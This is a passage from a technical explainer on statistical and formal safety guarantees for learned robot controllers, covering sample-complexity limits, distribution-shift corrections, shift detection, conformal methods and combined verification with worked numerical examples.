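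The 1% allowance is also large compared with the original certified region. For the quadrotor, 1% of the enlarged ellipsoid has more than twice that region's volume, so a policy could fail from every state in the region and still meet the limit. Curcio and colleagues tested the region separately and found no violations, which rules out such a widespread failure there. Random starts also rarely test states close to a steady hover, where a real quadrotor will often start. In twelve dimensions, only one start in 4,096 lies inside a concentric ellipsoid half as wide.

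Repeated checks also weaken the confidence. If engineers run twenty checks during training, the chance of passing a policy whose failure rate is above 1% could be as high as 20%, unless they divide δ among the checks.

The size of the region was still a useful sign of a policy's quality. Quadrotor policies from the first stage of training failed to complete a course in a more detailed simulator, while those from the last stage completed it and then flew the real quadrotor. The neural policies also finished the course in front of a powerful fan, where the linear controller failed.

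### How smoothness gives a guarantee for every state

To say anything about the states between the samples, engineers need an assumption about how quickly the system's behaviour can change. The usual one is a Lipschitz constant L. Let m(x) be the margin by which the inequality holds at state x. If m has Lipschitz constant L, then

> m(x) ≥ m(xᵢ) − L · (distance from x to xᵢ)

for every sample xᵢ. With L = 2 and a margin of at least 0.1 at each sample, the inequality holds at every state within 0.05 of a sample. If the samples leave no gaps, it holds everywhere. This is a true per-state guarantee, with no ε and no δ, and the induction behind the barrier certificate goes through.

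Suppose that the states fill a unit cube with n dimensions, and that distance means the largest difference in any one coordinate. A sample in the middle of a small cube with sides of 0.1 covers that whole cube, so 10ⁿ samples are enough. The table also shows what happens if L is twice as large:

| State variables | Samples for L = 2 | Samples for L = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,000 | 8,000 |
| 6 | 1 million | 64 million |
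| 12 | 10¹² | 4 × 10¹⁵ |

A computer that checks a million states per second would take 12 days to check 10¹² samples and 130 years to check 4 × 10¹⁵. With straight-line distance, the corners of each small cube are further from its centre, so a regular grid in twelve dimensions would need about 3 × 10¹⁸ samples even for L = 2. If the margin also depends on disturbances, each disturbance variable adds another dimension.

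Smoothness can also turn a statistical bound into a per-state guarantee. In the unit cube, the states within a distance r of any given state occupy a volume of at least rⁿ. If the inequality holds with a margin of 0.1 except in a region whose volume is less than 0.05ⁿ, that region cannot contain all the states within 0.05 of any point, so every state is within 0.05 of one where the margin holds. By smoothness, the inequality then holds everywhere. Boffi and colleagues likewise convert their bound for new runs into a statement about stability in general. But 0.05ⁿ is about 0.0001 in three dimensions and 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ in twelve. By the zero-failure rule, random sampling would need about 37,000 samples with no failures in three dimensions and 2 × 10¹⁶ in twelve, far more than the grid needs.

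The engineers also have to know L. The largest slope between any two samples gives only a lower limit on L, because the function could be steeper somewhere else. Multiplying limits for a network's layers gives an upper limit, but it is often far too high. Some robots have no finite L. If a robot's foot just clears a step from one state and just catches it from another, the next states are very different, however close the two starting states were.

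*CPED-NCBFs* (MS, Dsouza and Prakash, 2025) starts from covering conditions of this kind for barrier functions learned from expert demonstrations. It sets the margins by conformal prediction rather than from L, because a large L requires margins so large that the safe region becomes too small to be useful. The method measures violations on held-out states, retrains the network with a margin that would have removed most of those violations, and measures again. The resulting guarantee holds for most states in each region, not all, and it applies to the retrained network only if that network is checked on new states.

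In simulations of a simple vehicle with three state variables, the calibrated margins helped most when data were scarce:

| Training samples | Unsafe runs, fixed margin | Unsafe runs, calibrated margin |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 1.2% |
| 5,000 | 1.9% | 0.9% |
| 10,000 | 0.3% | 0.6% |

MS and colleagues simulated 100 runs for the comparison, so the small difference in the last row means little.

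### Gaussian-process and kernel bounds

Engineers often don't know the physics exactly and have to estimate part of them from measurements. Gaussian-process regression gives a prediction μ(x) of an unknown function f at each state, together with a standard deviation σ(x) that is larger further from the data. The familiar interval of two standard deviations covers one state at a time, and only if f is a random draw from the distribution that the engineers assumed beforehand. A per-state guarantee needs a uniform bound:

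> With confidence 1 − δ, for every state x at once:  |f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ β · σ(x)

Engineers can then treat the remaining error as a disturbance and check the barrier inequality for every value of f that the bound allows.

The size of β depends on the kernel, a function that expresses how closely related the values of f at two states should be. For a given kernel, f has a norm B that is larger the more sharply f varies. If the measurements have no noise, β equals B and the bound holds with certainty. For example, with B = 2 and a standard deviation of 0.05, the error is then at most 0.1. Noise adds a term to β that grows with the number of measurements.

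The main criticism is that nobody knows B in practice. If the true norm is 6, the error in the example could be 0.3, and the measurements might not reveal it. Data can show that a proposed value of B is too small but never that it is large enough, because f could have a narrow bump between two measurements. Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe argued in 2021 that the rigorous bounds were too cautious for most applications, so engineers often replaced β with a rule of thumb and lost the guarantee. Their own bounds are tighter but still require a limit on B.

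One can reply that every per-state guarantee rests on some assumption about the physics, and that a limit on how sharply an unknown force varies may be easier to defend than an exact formula for it. Assuming such a limit is reasonable for air resistance on a drone, but harder to defend for contact with unfamiliar objects, where forces can change abruptly. These methods also scale poorly with the number of state variables. Dietrich and colleagues note that data-driven methods that exploit the system's structure, including Gaussian processes, need exponentially more data as that number grows.

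### A lower limit on the number of samples

In July 2026, Liu and colleagues proved a limit on how many samples any method can save, compared with a grid, when it estimates a reachable set from independent random runs. The estimate must be accurate to within a distance r, which means that every reachable state is within r of the estimate and every state in the estimate is within r of a reachable one.

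Their assumptions are favourable. The physics are smooth, so the distance between two runs grows by a factor of at most e^(LT) in time T. The set of starting states has no thin spikes, and the sampling doesn't neglect any part of it. Even so, for any method there is a system that satisfies these assumptions and on which the method misses the target accuracy with probability above δ, unless the number of runs N is at least

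> (e^(LT) · R / r)ⁿ · ln(1/(2δ)) / 2ⁿ⁺¹

where R is the radius of a ball with the same volume as the starting set. For 99% confidence, LT = 1 and an accuracy of a tenth of R, this comes to about 4,900 runs with three state variables, 12 million with six and 8 × 10¹³ with twelve. Doubling the length of the runs multiplies these numbers by about 20, 400 and 160,000. Liu and colleagues also proved that a number of runs with the same exponential growth is enough to come within r of every reachable state.

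The limit doesn't apply to methods that use earlier results to choose the next starting state, such as the adversarial search in the robot-arm simulations. But the fitted error rates imply that the cost of this search also grows with the number of state variables:

| State variables | Extra runs to halve the error, random sampling | Extra runs to halve the error, adversarial search |
|---|---|---|
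| 4 | 12 times as many | 7 times as many |
| 6 | 27 times as many | 13 times as many |
| 8 | 65 times as many | 23 times as many |

The limit is also a worst case over all systems that meet the assumptions, and a particular robot may be a much easier case. Liu and colleagues suggest using known structure, such as conservation of energy or contraction, in which nearby runs converge. The corridor robot that halves its offset at every step is contracting. If the tester samples starting positions 1 cm apart, the gaps between the runs shrink to about a hundredth of a millimetre after ten steps.

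## When deployment differs from the sample

Suppose a company tests the corridor robot in 1,000 office corridors without a collision, which puts its failure rate there below 0.46% at 99% confidence. The company then sends the robot to a hospital with more people, wider doors and shinier floors. Like every statistical bound so far, this one assumes that the robot will be used in conditions like those sampled, and more office tests can't make the hospital meet that assumption.

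Deployment can differ from the sample for several reasons, and engineers know different things about each. When the world changes, they may know very little about the change until the robot is deployed. When the sample came from an inaccurate simulator, they can run the policy in both the simulator and the real world and compare the results. When they update the policy, the robot visits different states even if the building stays the same, much as a cloned policy drifts away from its expert's states, but they know exactly how the old and new policies choose actions.

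### Correcting a bound for a known shift

Let D′ be the distribution met in use and F′ the failure rate under it. As the reweighting argument showed, the failure rate rises at most M-fold if the density ratio D′(E)/D(E) never exceeds M:

> F′ ≤ M · F

With M = 10, a limit of 0.46% becomes 4.6%. The failure rate can rise that much if every corridor where the robot fails becomes ten times as common.

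The Kullback–Leibler divergence from the PAC-Bayes bounds also applies to distributions of environments, where KL(D′‖D) is the average of ln(D′(E)/D(E)) over environments from D′. If we sort all environments into failures and successes and compare only the two totals, we discard information, which can't increase the divergence. Therefore

> kl(F′‖F) ≤ KL(D′‖D), and so F′ ≤ F + √( KL(D′‖D) / 2 )

For a divergence of 0.02, the square root is 0.1, so the limit rises by 10 percentage points to about 10.5%. A policy that fails half the time could come close to that increase, going from 50% to nearly 60%, but a policy that rarely fails can't. For F = 0.46%, solving the kl inequality directly gives a limit of only 2.4%.

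The right correction depends on what has changed. Suppose slippery tiles go from one corridor in 10,000 to one in 200 and everything else stays the same. The density ratio is 50, which gives a failure rate limit of 23%, and the divergence is about 0.015, which gives 2.0%. But only an extra 0.49% of corridors now have a tile, so the failure rate can rise by at most 0.49 percentage points, which gives a limit of 0.95%.

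Both the density ratio and the divergence are infinite if the new environment contains anything that D never produces. If 2% of hospital corridors contain a bed and no office corridor does, neither correction gives a bound. Counting every run in a corridor with a bed as a failure still gives one, provided the other 98% of corridors resemble the offices. The robot then fails in at most about 2.5% of runs.

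### The robust PAC-Bayes bound

Majumdar and colleagues build a divergence correction into their training method. Let b be the ordinary PAC-Bayes limit in its square-root version, and let B be the largest divergence that the engineers want to allow. When the cost is 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, their robust bound simplifies to

> F′(P) ≤ B + ln( 1 + (e − 1) · b )

With no shift, B is zero and the formula should ideally return b, but it turns 0.46% into 0.79% and 12.1% into 18.9%. For small b, the result is about 1.7 times b. This happens because the underlying inequality, due to Donsker and Varadhan, holds for the cost multiplied by any positive λ, while the stated form fixes λ at 1. Letting λ approach zero would recover b when there is no shift. For b = 0.46% and a divergence of 0.02, λ = 1 is a fairly good choice and gives 2.8%, close to the 2.4% from the kl inequality.

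As with the ordinary bound, Majumdar and colleagues compute the final guarantee from the kl inequality, which has no such penalty when B is zero. They tested the method on the simulated wheeled robot. The training environments contained mostly thin cylinders, while the new ones contained cylinders of all radii between 10 cm and 1.1 m in equal proportion. The divergence between the two distributions was about 0.08. All limits hold with 99% confidence:

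| Training environments | Ordinary limit, old distribution | Robust limit, new distribution | Measured failure rate, new distribution | Limit after training on the new distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 10.7% | 27.6% | 8.1% | 17.0% |
| 1,000 | 8.9% | 23.8% | 8.0% | 13.8% |
| 5,000 | 7.0% | 19.7% | 8.2% | 11.0% |
| 10,000 | 6.6% | 18.5% | 8.0% | 9.6% |

With 5,000 environments, the robust policy's measured failure rate was above the ordinary limit, so the limit needed some correction. But the correction weakens the guarantee so much that 500 environments from the new distribution gave a better one than 10,000 from the old distribution.

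The team could calculate the divergence because they had chosen both distributions. A company that moves its robot to a hospital has no formula for either. It could try to estimate the divergence from sampled hospital corridors, but comparing two distributions over whole buildings is much harder than estimating one failure rate. If it can safely test the robot in 460 randomly chosen hospital corridors and sees no failures, it gets a 1% limit on the failure rate directly, without the divergence. The corrections are most useful when engineers know which feature has changed and how common it is now, as with the tiles.

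### From simulation to hardware

Vincent, Feldman and Schwager (2023), in *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts*, derive bounds from simulated runs by assuming that the simulator is exact. They acknowledge that no simulator is exact in practice, and they calculate the effect of simulator error. For failure rates, they describe this error by a number α, the largest amount by which the real rate may exceed the simulated one.

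A small α can noticeably weaken a tight bound. If the real robot fails 0.2 percentage points more often than the simulated one, confidence in the 0.46% limit can fall from 99% to about 93%. If the simulated robot never fails but the real one fails in 0.5% of runs because the simulator leaves out a kind of crash, the limit is certain to be false.

To restore the confidence, Vincent and colleagues add α to the limit. This is valid, but it requires engineers to assume how much worse the robot does in reality, which is most of what they wanted to find out. The correction is more informative for continuous costs, such as the energy used in a run. To bound the cost that 95% of real runs stay below, with an allowance of two percentage points for the difference between simulation and reality, engineers bound the cost that 97% of simulated runs stay below. At 99% confidence, this raises the minimum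 number of runs from 90 to 152. With an allowance of five points, no bound is possible. In experiments with simulated walking robots, the corrected bounds held with the intended confidence as long as the shift stayed within the allowance. But the "real" robot in these tests was also simulated, with a different amount of noise in its starting state. Vincent and colleagues concede that choosing α for an actual robot may be hard.

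Badithela and colleagues measure the simulator's error instead, by running the policy in matched real and simulated environments. How much this helps depends on how well simulated scores predict real ones. They tested an arm on about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. For one policy, the correlation between real and simulated scores was 0.72, and 700 extra simulations narrowed the 90% confidence interval from 0.187 to 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. For another policy, the correlation was 0.59 when the objects could start in any of four positions. When the team left out the hardest position, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and the simulations gave no benefit. The policy did well almost everywhere else, and the simulator couldn't predict the few remaining differences.

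To get a correlation as high as 0.72, the team had to use the same random seed in simulation and in the real world and average over many slightly different simulated starting positions. The experiment did not fully meet the theorem's requirement that the extra simulated environments come from the same distribution as the real ones, because no collection of thousands of real objects with matching 3D models exists. The team instead took the extra objects from another collection and removed those with no counterpart among the real ones. This may have introduced another distribution shift, though probably a small one.

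### Detecting a changed world

If engineers can't limit a shift in advance, they may be able to detect it. Farid, Veer and colleagues (2021), in *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning*, use a PAC-Bayes bound as an alarm. They first train a policy with a guaranteed limit on its average cost. For this they use a version of the bound that covers a single policy drawn from the posterior, because a robot in operation can't average over many policies. If the average cost over n new environments exceeds the limit by τ, the probability of a result at least that bad without a harmful shift is at most

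> exp(−2nτ²)

For a policy trained to grasp mugs, the limit on the failure rate was 10%. If the arm fails on three new objects in a row, the observed failure rate exceeds that limit by τ = 0.9. The probability of a gap this large is at most 0.8% if the limit holds and the new objects come from the same distribution as the training mugs. When bowls replaced the mugs, the detector raised the alarm after four bowls in simulation and three on the real arm.

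Changes that don't affect performance don't set off this alarm. Farid and colleagues compared it with two standard detectors that look for unusual network outputs. Those detectors performed about as well when the change made the task harder, but they also reacted to harmless changes and had no guarantee on false alarms.

Small shifts take much longer to detect. If the corridor robot's failure rate rises from 0.46% to 4.6%, the formula needs about 870 runs to bring the p-value below 5%, and we would expect 40 collisions by then. An exact binomial test is much faster for rare failures. Two collisions in 77 runs would be enough, and at the higher failure rate the chance of seeing at least two is about 87%. Both tests require choosing the number of runs beforehand. The robot also has to fail before anyone learns that the guarantee no longer holds. Farid and colleagues reduce this problem in their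 drone experiments with a cost function that rises as the drone gets closer to an obstacle, so near misses also count as evidence.

The detector can also return "within distribution", which means that the new environments are no harder than the old ones, or "unknown". The engineers choose the maximum rates of false alarms and false "within distribution" verdicts. But the detector can't return "within distribution" for a very good policy. That verdict requires the new average cost to be clearly below a lower limit on the old one, and the limit is zero or less for a policy that never failed in training. The verdict for such a policy will be "unknown" even if the robot works in the hospital for years without a collision.

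### Adapting the error margin during operation

Adaptive conformal inference doesn't try to identify the shift. At each step, the robot predicts its next clearance and adds an error margin based on its past prediction errors. If the actual error is larger than the margin, the step counts as a miss. The method then adjusts the permitted error rate αₖ, where α is the long-run target, eₖ is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, and γ is the step size:

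> αₖ₊₁ = αₖ + γ(α − eₖ)

αₖ falls after a miss, which widens the margin, and rises slightly after a correct prediction, which can shrink it. If αₖ reaches zero, the margin covers every possible error, so the next step can't be a miss and αₖ never falls below −γ. Summing the updates over T steps therefore gives at most αT + 1 + α/γ misses. With α = 1% and γ = 0.005, that is at most 103 misses in 10,000 steps. This bound requires no assumption about the distribution, so it holds even if an adversary changes the world at every step.

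However, the guarantee limits only how often misses occur in the long run. After 5,000 steps without a miss, αₖ has risen from 0.01 to 0.26. If the floor then becomes slippery, the robot could miss at 53 steps in a row before the margin covers every error. At ten steps a second, it would drive for more than five seconds with margins that are too small, and the long-run miss rate would still be on target.

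Wu, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments*, criticise the standard rule for reacting the same way to a near miss and a catastrophe. They replace eₖ with eₖ(1 + βc), where c rates the severity of the safety violation from 0 to 1 and β sets how much weight severity gets. With β = 10, a miss with the worst possible violation lowers αₖ by 0.055 instead of 0.005. In the slippery-floor example, the margin would then cover every error after five such misses instead of 53. Wu and colleagues prove limits on both the long-run frequency of violations and their average cost. In experiments, their controller did better than the standard rule on both measures.

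Even one severe violation may be too many, let alone five. A margin that covers every possible error may also leave a moving robot with no acceptable action, since it can't stop instantly. These methods suit systems that can recover from a violation, such as a robot that drifts out of its lane in an empty warehouse, better than systems where any violation is itself an accident.

### Shift caused by updating the policy

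A safety margin estimated under one policy may not hold for a new policy built with it. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman et al., 2026) studies controllers that rely on an imperfect model and a barrier function. The safety proof holds if the model's error stays below a margin r throughout the run. Engineers can run an existing policy, record the largest error in each run and set r by conformal prediction. They then use r to build a new controller, which visits different states and gives different commands, so the errors may be larger.

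In one of their examples, x is the robot's distance from a wall. The model predicts that a command u moves the robot away from the wall at speed u, but the real robot moves towards the wall at speed (1 + x)u. The old policy always gives the same negative command, so the robot moves away from the wall and every run is safe. The engineers measure the model's errors in these runs and use them to set the margin r. At the wall, the new controller must choose a command whose predicted speed away from the wall is at least r, so the real robot drives into the wall at speed r or faster. The model's error there is at least 2r. A larger r would only raise this minimum speed.

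To prevent this, Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues limit how much the error can grow in each update and include that growth in the margin. As a simplified example, suppose that changing the margin raises the largest error by at most half the change. The current margin is 1.4, and new runs give a conformal threshold of 1.1. Lowering the margin to 1.1 would be unsafe, because the errors could then reach 1.1 + 0.15 = 1.25. A margin of 1.2 works, because the errors stay within 1.1 + 0.1 = 1.2. The engineers then collect new runs with the updated controller and repeat the calculation. The probabilistic guarantee holds after each update, but calculating the growth requires limits on how strongly the closed loop reacts to a changed command.

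*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) uses density ratios instead. It starts from a policy whose risk is known to be acceptable, reweights data from earlier policies to estimate the new policy's risk, and restricts the new policy to keep that estimate below the chosen level. Engineers can compute the density ratio only for this kind of shift, in which only the policy changes. The physics affect the probability of a given run equally under both policies and cancel out, so the ratio is the product, over all steps, of the new policy's probability for the chosen action divided by the old policy's.

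This product can grow quickly. If the new policy is never more than 1% more likely than the old one to choose any action, the ratio for a run of seventy steps is at most about 2, and a limit of 0.46% becomes 0.92%. If it can be 5% more likely at each step, the ratio can reach about 30 and the limit 14%. The method also requires each policy to have some probability of taking any action that the others might take. A deterministic policy that turns the wheel by 12 degrees where the old one always turned it by 11 doesn't meet this condition. When new test runs are easy to collect, as in simulation, testing the updated policy from scratch is simpler and avoids both problems.

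### How proofs respond to the same changes

A proof that allows sideways pushes of up to 10 cm per step holds regardless of how often or in what order the pushes come. If slippery tiles spread from a few corridors to all of them, the proof still applies as long as no tile pushes the robot more than 10 cm per step. The statistical limit on the crash rate, however, could rise to 100%, because the robot may crash on every slippery tile.

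If wet floors push the robot by 15 cm, however, the proof no longer applies. The robot may still be safe, since it may tolerate larger pushes than the proof assumed. The corridor robot that halves its offset at each step stays within 30 cm of the centre line under pushes of 15 cm, and within the 70 cm limit under pushes smaller than 35 cm. For a neural network, the engineers would have to run the verifier again with the larger disturbance set, and it might return "unknown".

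Policy updates are a problem for verification too, because engineers need a new proof for the new network. They can keep using their disturbance set if it holds in every state and for every command. But if they estimated it from runs of the old policy, they face the same circularity as Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues.

A disturbance outside the assumed set is usually easier to detect during operation than a change in the distribution. The robot can compare its measured position at each step with the position the model predicted. A single push of 15 cm proves that the assumption is false, and the corridor robot is then at most 25 cm from the centre line, so it still has time to stop. One hospital corridor isn't enough to establish that the distribution has changed, unless it contains something the old distribution ruled out. Detecting the change may take dozens of runs and several collisions.

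This advantage depends on reliable measurements. When a shiny surface deflects the laser, as in the hallways where Ivanov and colleagues' car crashed, a robot that calculates its position from the same laser may detect no unusual disturbance. A glass door that is missing from the model and undetected by the laser produces no discrepancy until the robot hits it.

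## Using statistical bounds and verification together

A proof about the corridor robot has to assume that the laser is accurate enough. Nobody can prove this for a real laser in a building with glass doors, but engineers can measure how often it is wrong. They can therefore divide the safety claim into two parts. They prove that a run is safe if the assumption holds throughout the run, and they put a statistical bound on how often the assumption fails.

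### A conditional proof and a bound on its assumption

Suppose that the robot estimates its offset from the centre line by laser and corrects half of the estimated offset at each step. It also receives pushes of up to 20 cm to either side, and offsets of 70 cm or more are unsafe. If the estimate is never wrong by more than e centimetres, a robot at offset x will have a next offset of at most

> 0.5|x| + 0.5e + 20

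If |x| is at most e + 40, this is also at most e + 40. The robot starts within 10 cm of the centre line, so it never gets more than e + 40 cm from the line. So if the error always stays below 30 cm, the offset stays below 70 cm. The proof covers every start, every sequence of pushes and every pattern of errors below 30 cm.

A collision can then happen only in a run with a larger error:

> Pr [collision] ≤ Pr [error of 30 cm or more at some step of the run]

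To bound the right-hand side, the engineers make 1,000 runs in new environments, track the robot's true position with a motion-capture system, and record the largest error in each run. If no error reaches 30 cm, they can conclude with 99% confidence that errors that large occur in at most 0.46% of runs. The same bound applies to collisions.

The bound has to apply to whole runs. If 0.46% only limits the probability of a large error at a single step, the union bound limits the probability of at least one large error in a 200-step run to 92%. Even if errors at different steps were independent, up to 60% of runs could contain a large one.

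The errors must also come from runs in which the robot steers by its own estimates. If a person drives it down the middle of the corridor, the sample will contain few readings from near the wall, where the laser may be less accurate. When the robot steers itself, one error can take it towards the wall and make the next error larger.

The proof lets engineers draw conclusions about conditions that the test runs did not include. If the largest error in the 1,000 runs was 10 cm, the same calculation shows that the robot can tolerate any push below 30 cm, even if no run contained a push that strong. This holds only if stronger pushes don't make the laser less accurate. The proof isn't needed for the limit of 0.46%, since 1,000 runs without a collision would give that limit directly. Counting collisions may give a better limit, because a run with a 35 cm error counts against the assumption even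 if the robot stays clear of the wall.

The combined result is still an average over environments, so the robot may always crash beside one particular glass wall.

### Learning how fast runs drift apart

Fan, Qi and colleagues (2017), in *DRYVR*, applied this kind of reasoning to driver-assistance systems such as automatic emergency braking. The code that decides when to brake is simple enough to analyse, but the car's motion depends on hundreds of parameters and is available only as a simulator. To compute a reachable set from simulations, one has to know how far apart two runs can drift if they start close together. DryVR learns this from data:

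1. Simulate the car in one driving mode, such as braking or changing lanes, from random starting states.
2. Measure how the distance between each pair of runs changes over time.
3. Find constants K and γ such that, in the data, the distance at time t is never more than K · e^(γt) times the starting distance.
4. Simulate runs from starting states that cover the whole starting set, and surround each run with a tube of the corresponding width.
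5. If no tube touches the unsafe set, report that the car is safe. Otherwise, look for a counterexample or divide the starting set into smaller pieces and try again.

With K = 1 and γ = 0.1 per second, for example, two runs that start 10 cm apart are at most 27 cm apart after ten seconds. Taking logarithms turns step 3 into finding a straight line above a set of points, which a computer can do quickly. DryVR took three and a half minutes to verify that one car could overtake another and less than a minute to verify a merging manoeuvre. When the cars in the merging test started in less favourable positions, it found a collision.

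Fan and colleagues show that the tool's result is correct if the learned constants are right for every pair of runs. To bound how often the constants are wrong, they use a formula equivalent to the zero-failure rule. Their proof assumes the constants were chosen before the points were drawn, but the algorithm fits the constants to those points. Under the scenario bound, fitting two constants raises the limit as much as one failure would, so the limit after 1,000 independent points should be 0.66% instead of 0.46%.

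The small number of independent points is a bigger problem. A single run supplies between 100 and 10,000 points, but they depend on each other. Twenty runs make only ten separate pairs, and with ten pairs the scenario bound guarantees, at 99% confidence, only that the constants fail for at most about half of all new pairs.

The team's validation test is better evidence. With more than 20 training runs, the constants were correct for over 99.9% of the points in 1,000 new runs. With more than ten, they were correct for 96%. But these are percentages of points, and if each pair of runs has 100 points, errors at 0.1% of points could affect up to 10% of pairs. Engineers who want a figure for whole runs can test the finished tubes instead. If 460 new runs all stay inside the tubes, engineers can be 99% confident that at least 99% of runs will.

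### Camera errors in a model checker

*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) studies an experimental Boeing system that uses a camera to keep an aircraft near the centre line of a taxiway. A 24-layer network estimates the aircraft's distance from the line and its heading error from each image, and a controller uses these estimates to steer. For the analysis, the paper replaces the camera and the network with a table of error rates.

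The team divided distances and headings into a few classes and compared the network's estimates with the truth on 11,108 images. These are the results for heading:

| True class | Images | Estimated as 0 | Estimated as 1 | Estimated as 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7,035 | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| 1 | 2,101 | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| 2 | 1,972 | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

They then built a finite model of the closed loop. At each step, the model draws a heading estimate at random from the row for the true heading, draws a distance estimate in the same way, and uses the controller and a simple description of the aircraft's motion to find the next state. The probabilistic model checker PRISM computes the chance that the aircraft ever gets more than 8 metres from the line or turns by more than 35 degrees. The size of the table depends only on the number of classes, so a much larger network would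 not make the calculation harder.

The table gives a separate error rate for each true state, so engineers can reuse it when they change the controller. With the new controller, the aircraft may spend more time off the centre line, but the model checker accounts for that. A bound on errors per run would have to be estimated again from new runs.

The entries in the table are estimates. For example, the network never mistook class 1 for class 2 in 2,101 images, so the model assigns this error zero probability, but by the zero-failure rule its probability could be as high as 0.22% at 99% confidence. To account for this uncertainty, the team also used a tool called FACT, which takes the number of images behind each entry and computes a confidence interval for the final safety probability.

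This interval doesn't account for the model's more basic assumption that each step draws a new error, independently of earlier errors in the same state. Real errors often persist because the light or weather that causes them persists. Suppose a network misjudges the heading in 2% of images by day and 60% at dusk, and that both conditions are equally common. The average error rate is 31%, so a model with a single table for both conditions puts the probability of three errors in a row at 3%. The correct figure is almost 11%, because the probability at dusk is about 22%.

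*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) addresses part of this problem by building a separate table for each environment condition. It also allows the network's outputs to differ from the states in the model, which the earlier method did not. Errors can still persist because of factors the listed conditions don't cover, such as a mark on the lens.

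Păsăreanu and colleagues also tested a guard that checks each image against rules extracted from the network before the controller uses the network's estimate. In their test, 82.1% of the images passed. If an image fails, the system takes another one, and after a set number of failures it stops or switches to a safe mode. If failures were independent, three in a row would happen about 0.6% of the time. But a second image of the same taxiway taken a moment later will probably look much like the first, so the real system may stop more often than the model predicts.

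Păsăreanu and colleagues also assume that the test images are drawn independently from the distribution the system encounters in use and that this distribution never changes. They call relaxing these assumptions a challenging task for future research.

### Error margins in barrier conditions

Engineers with only an approximate model of the physics can treat the model's error like a sensor error. Hsu and Tsukamoto (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in Data-Driven Nonlinear Control*, learn a model from data and measure its largest error in each of a set of closed-loop runs. Conformal prediction uses these errors to set a threshold q that the largest error in a new run stays below with a chosen probability.

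They then add q to the condition for a control barrier function. Let h(x) be a safety margin that is negative in unsafe states, let s(x) be its steepness at x, and let γ be a positive constant. The controller must choose a command for which

> predicted rate of change of h ≥ −γ · h(x) + s(x) · q

The true rate of change differs from the predicted one by at most s(x) times the model's error. If the error stays below q throughout the run, the true rate is at least −γ · h(x), so h can shrink towards zero but never become negative.

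In their cruise control example, a car must stay at least as far behind another as it travels in one second, so h is the gap minus that distance. The threshold was 0.102 for runs of five seconds and an error rate of 5%. The steepness of h is √2, so the extra term is about 0.14. When h is zero, the controller must therefore choose an action that the model predicts will increase h by at least 14 cm per second, to be sure that h doesn't shrink. In 30 simulated runs, the car kept its distance with this controller but got too close with one that lacked the extra term. In another test, a small car had to drive around an obstacle at 1 m/s. The model was much less accurate, with a threshold of 0.554 for ten seconds and an error rate of 10%, but the car still avoided the obstacle, which it did only with the extra term.

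The guarantee requires the errors in new runs to be exchangeable with those in the calibration runs. Hsu and Tsukamoto assume this even when the runs use different controllers. The assumption can fail, as in the earlier example of the robot that drives into a wall after a policy update.

The barrier condition must also hold at every state the robot visits, and a neural network trained on sampled states may violate it slightly. Hsu and Tsukamoto use the largest violation in each of a second set of runs to set a second threshold, r. The margin h can then fall as low as −r/γ. With γ = 2 and r = 0.1, for example, the limit is −0.05, so engineers would have to include a buffer of at least 0.05 when they define h. The two error rates add, so allowing 5% for each gives a guarantee for 90% of runs.

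### Conformal reachability

Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, use conformal error bounds to enlarge predicted runs instead of tightening a barrier condition. Their method verifies a policy without knowing the physics:

1. Train a network to predict the next state from the current state and action.
2. Run the policy from 1,000 random starting states and measure how far each actual run departs from the predicted one.
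3. Choose a box size for each step so that the whole run stays inside the boxes around its predicted states with a probability of 90%.
4. Predict the runs from 2,000 new starting states, and count how many have boxes that never touch the unsafe set.

Their theorem combines the results. If v is the share of the N new starts that pass, α is the conformal error rate, and δ accounts for the limited number of starts, then

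> probability of a safe run ≥ ( v − √( ln(2/δ) / 2N ) ) · (1 − α) · (1 − δ)

Ma and colleagues use N = 2,000, α = 10% and δ = 5%. Even if every start passes, the formula gives only 82.9%.

The theorem assumes that the boxes contain the run with 90% probability from every starting state. Vovk's result shows that conformal prediction can't guarantee this for continuous states without further assumptions. But the usual guarantee, which averages over starting states, is enough for a simpler argument. A run can be unsafe only if it leaves its boxes or if its boxes touch the unsafe set. On average over calibration samples, at most 10% of runs leave their boxes. If all 2,000 starts pass, the probability that a run's boxes touch the unsafe set is at most 0.15%, with 95% confidence. The failure rate is therefore at most about 10.2%, which is better than the theorem's bound.

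Direct testing would still give a much lower limit on the failure rate. If none of the 1,000 calibration runs was unsafe, the failure rate is below 0.3% at 95% confidence. The conformal method gives a higher limit because it counts every run that leaves its boxes as a possible failure, although most such runs may be safe.

Its main advantage is that engineers can use it during training. Ma and colleagues jointly train the policy, the predictor and a network that estimates the box sizes, and collect new runs with the latest policy in each round. They gradually increase the number of steps over which the policy has to stay safe. On the task of balancing a pole on a cart, policies from five other safe-learning methods had no useful guarantee beyond 20 steps, or one second. The new method's policy had a useful guarantee for at least 50 steps, or 2.5 seconds. It also violated the safety limits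 very rarely in runs much longer than the method could verify.

Two of the other methods also produced drone policies with long guarantees, but these drones had learned to barely move. Ma and colleagues therefore report reward alongside safety.

They tried two ways of setting the box sizes. One divides the 10% error rate equally among the steps, and the other scores each run by its worst step, with weights chosen from 100 of the calibration runs. The results were nearly the same in most tasks because the errors were similar at every step. But dividing the error rate limits the length of a run. With 1,000 calibration runs, a conformal threshold can't have an error rate much below 0.1%, so this method covers at most 100 steps.

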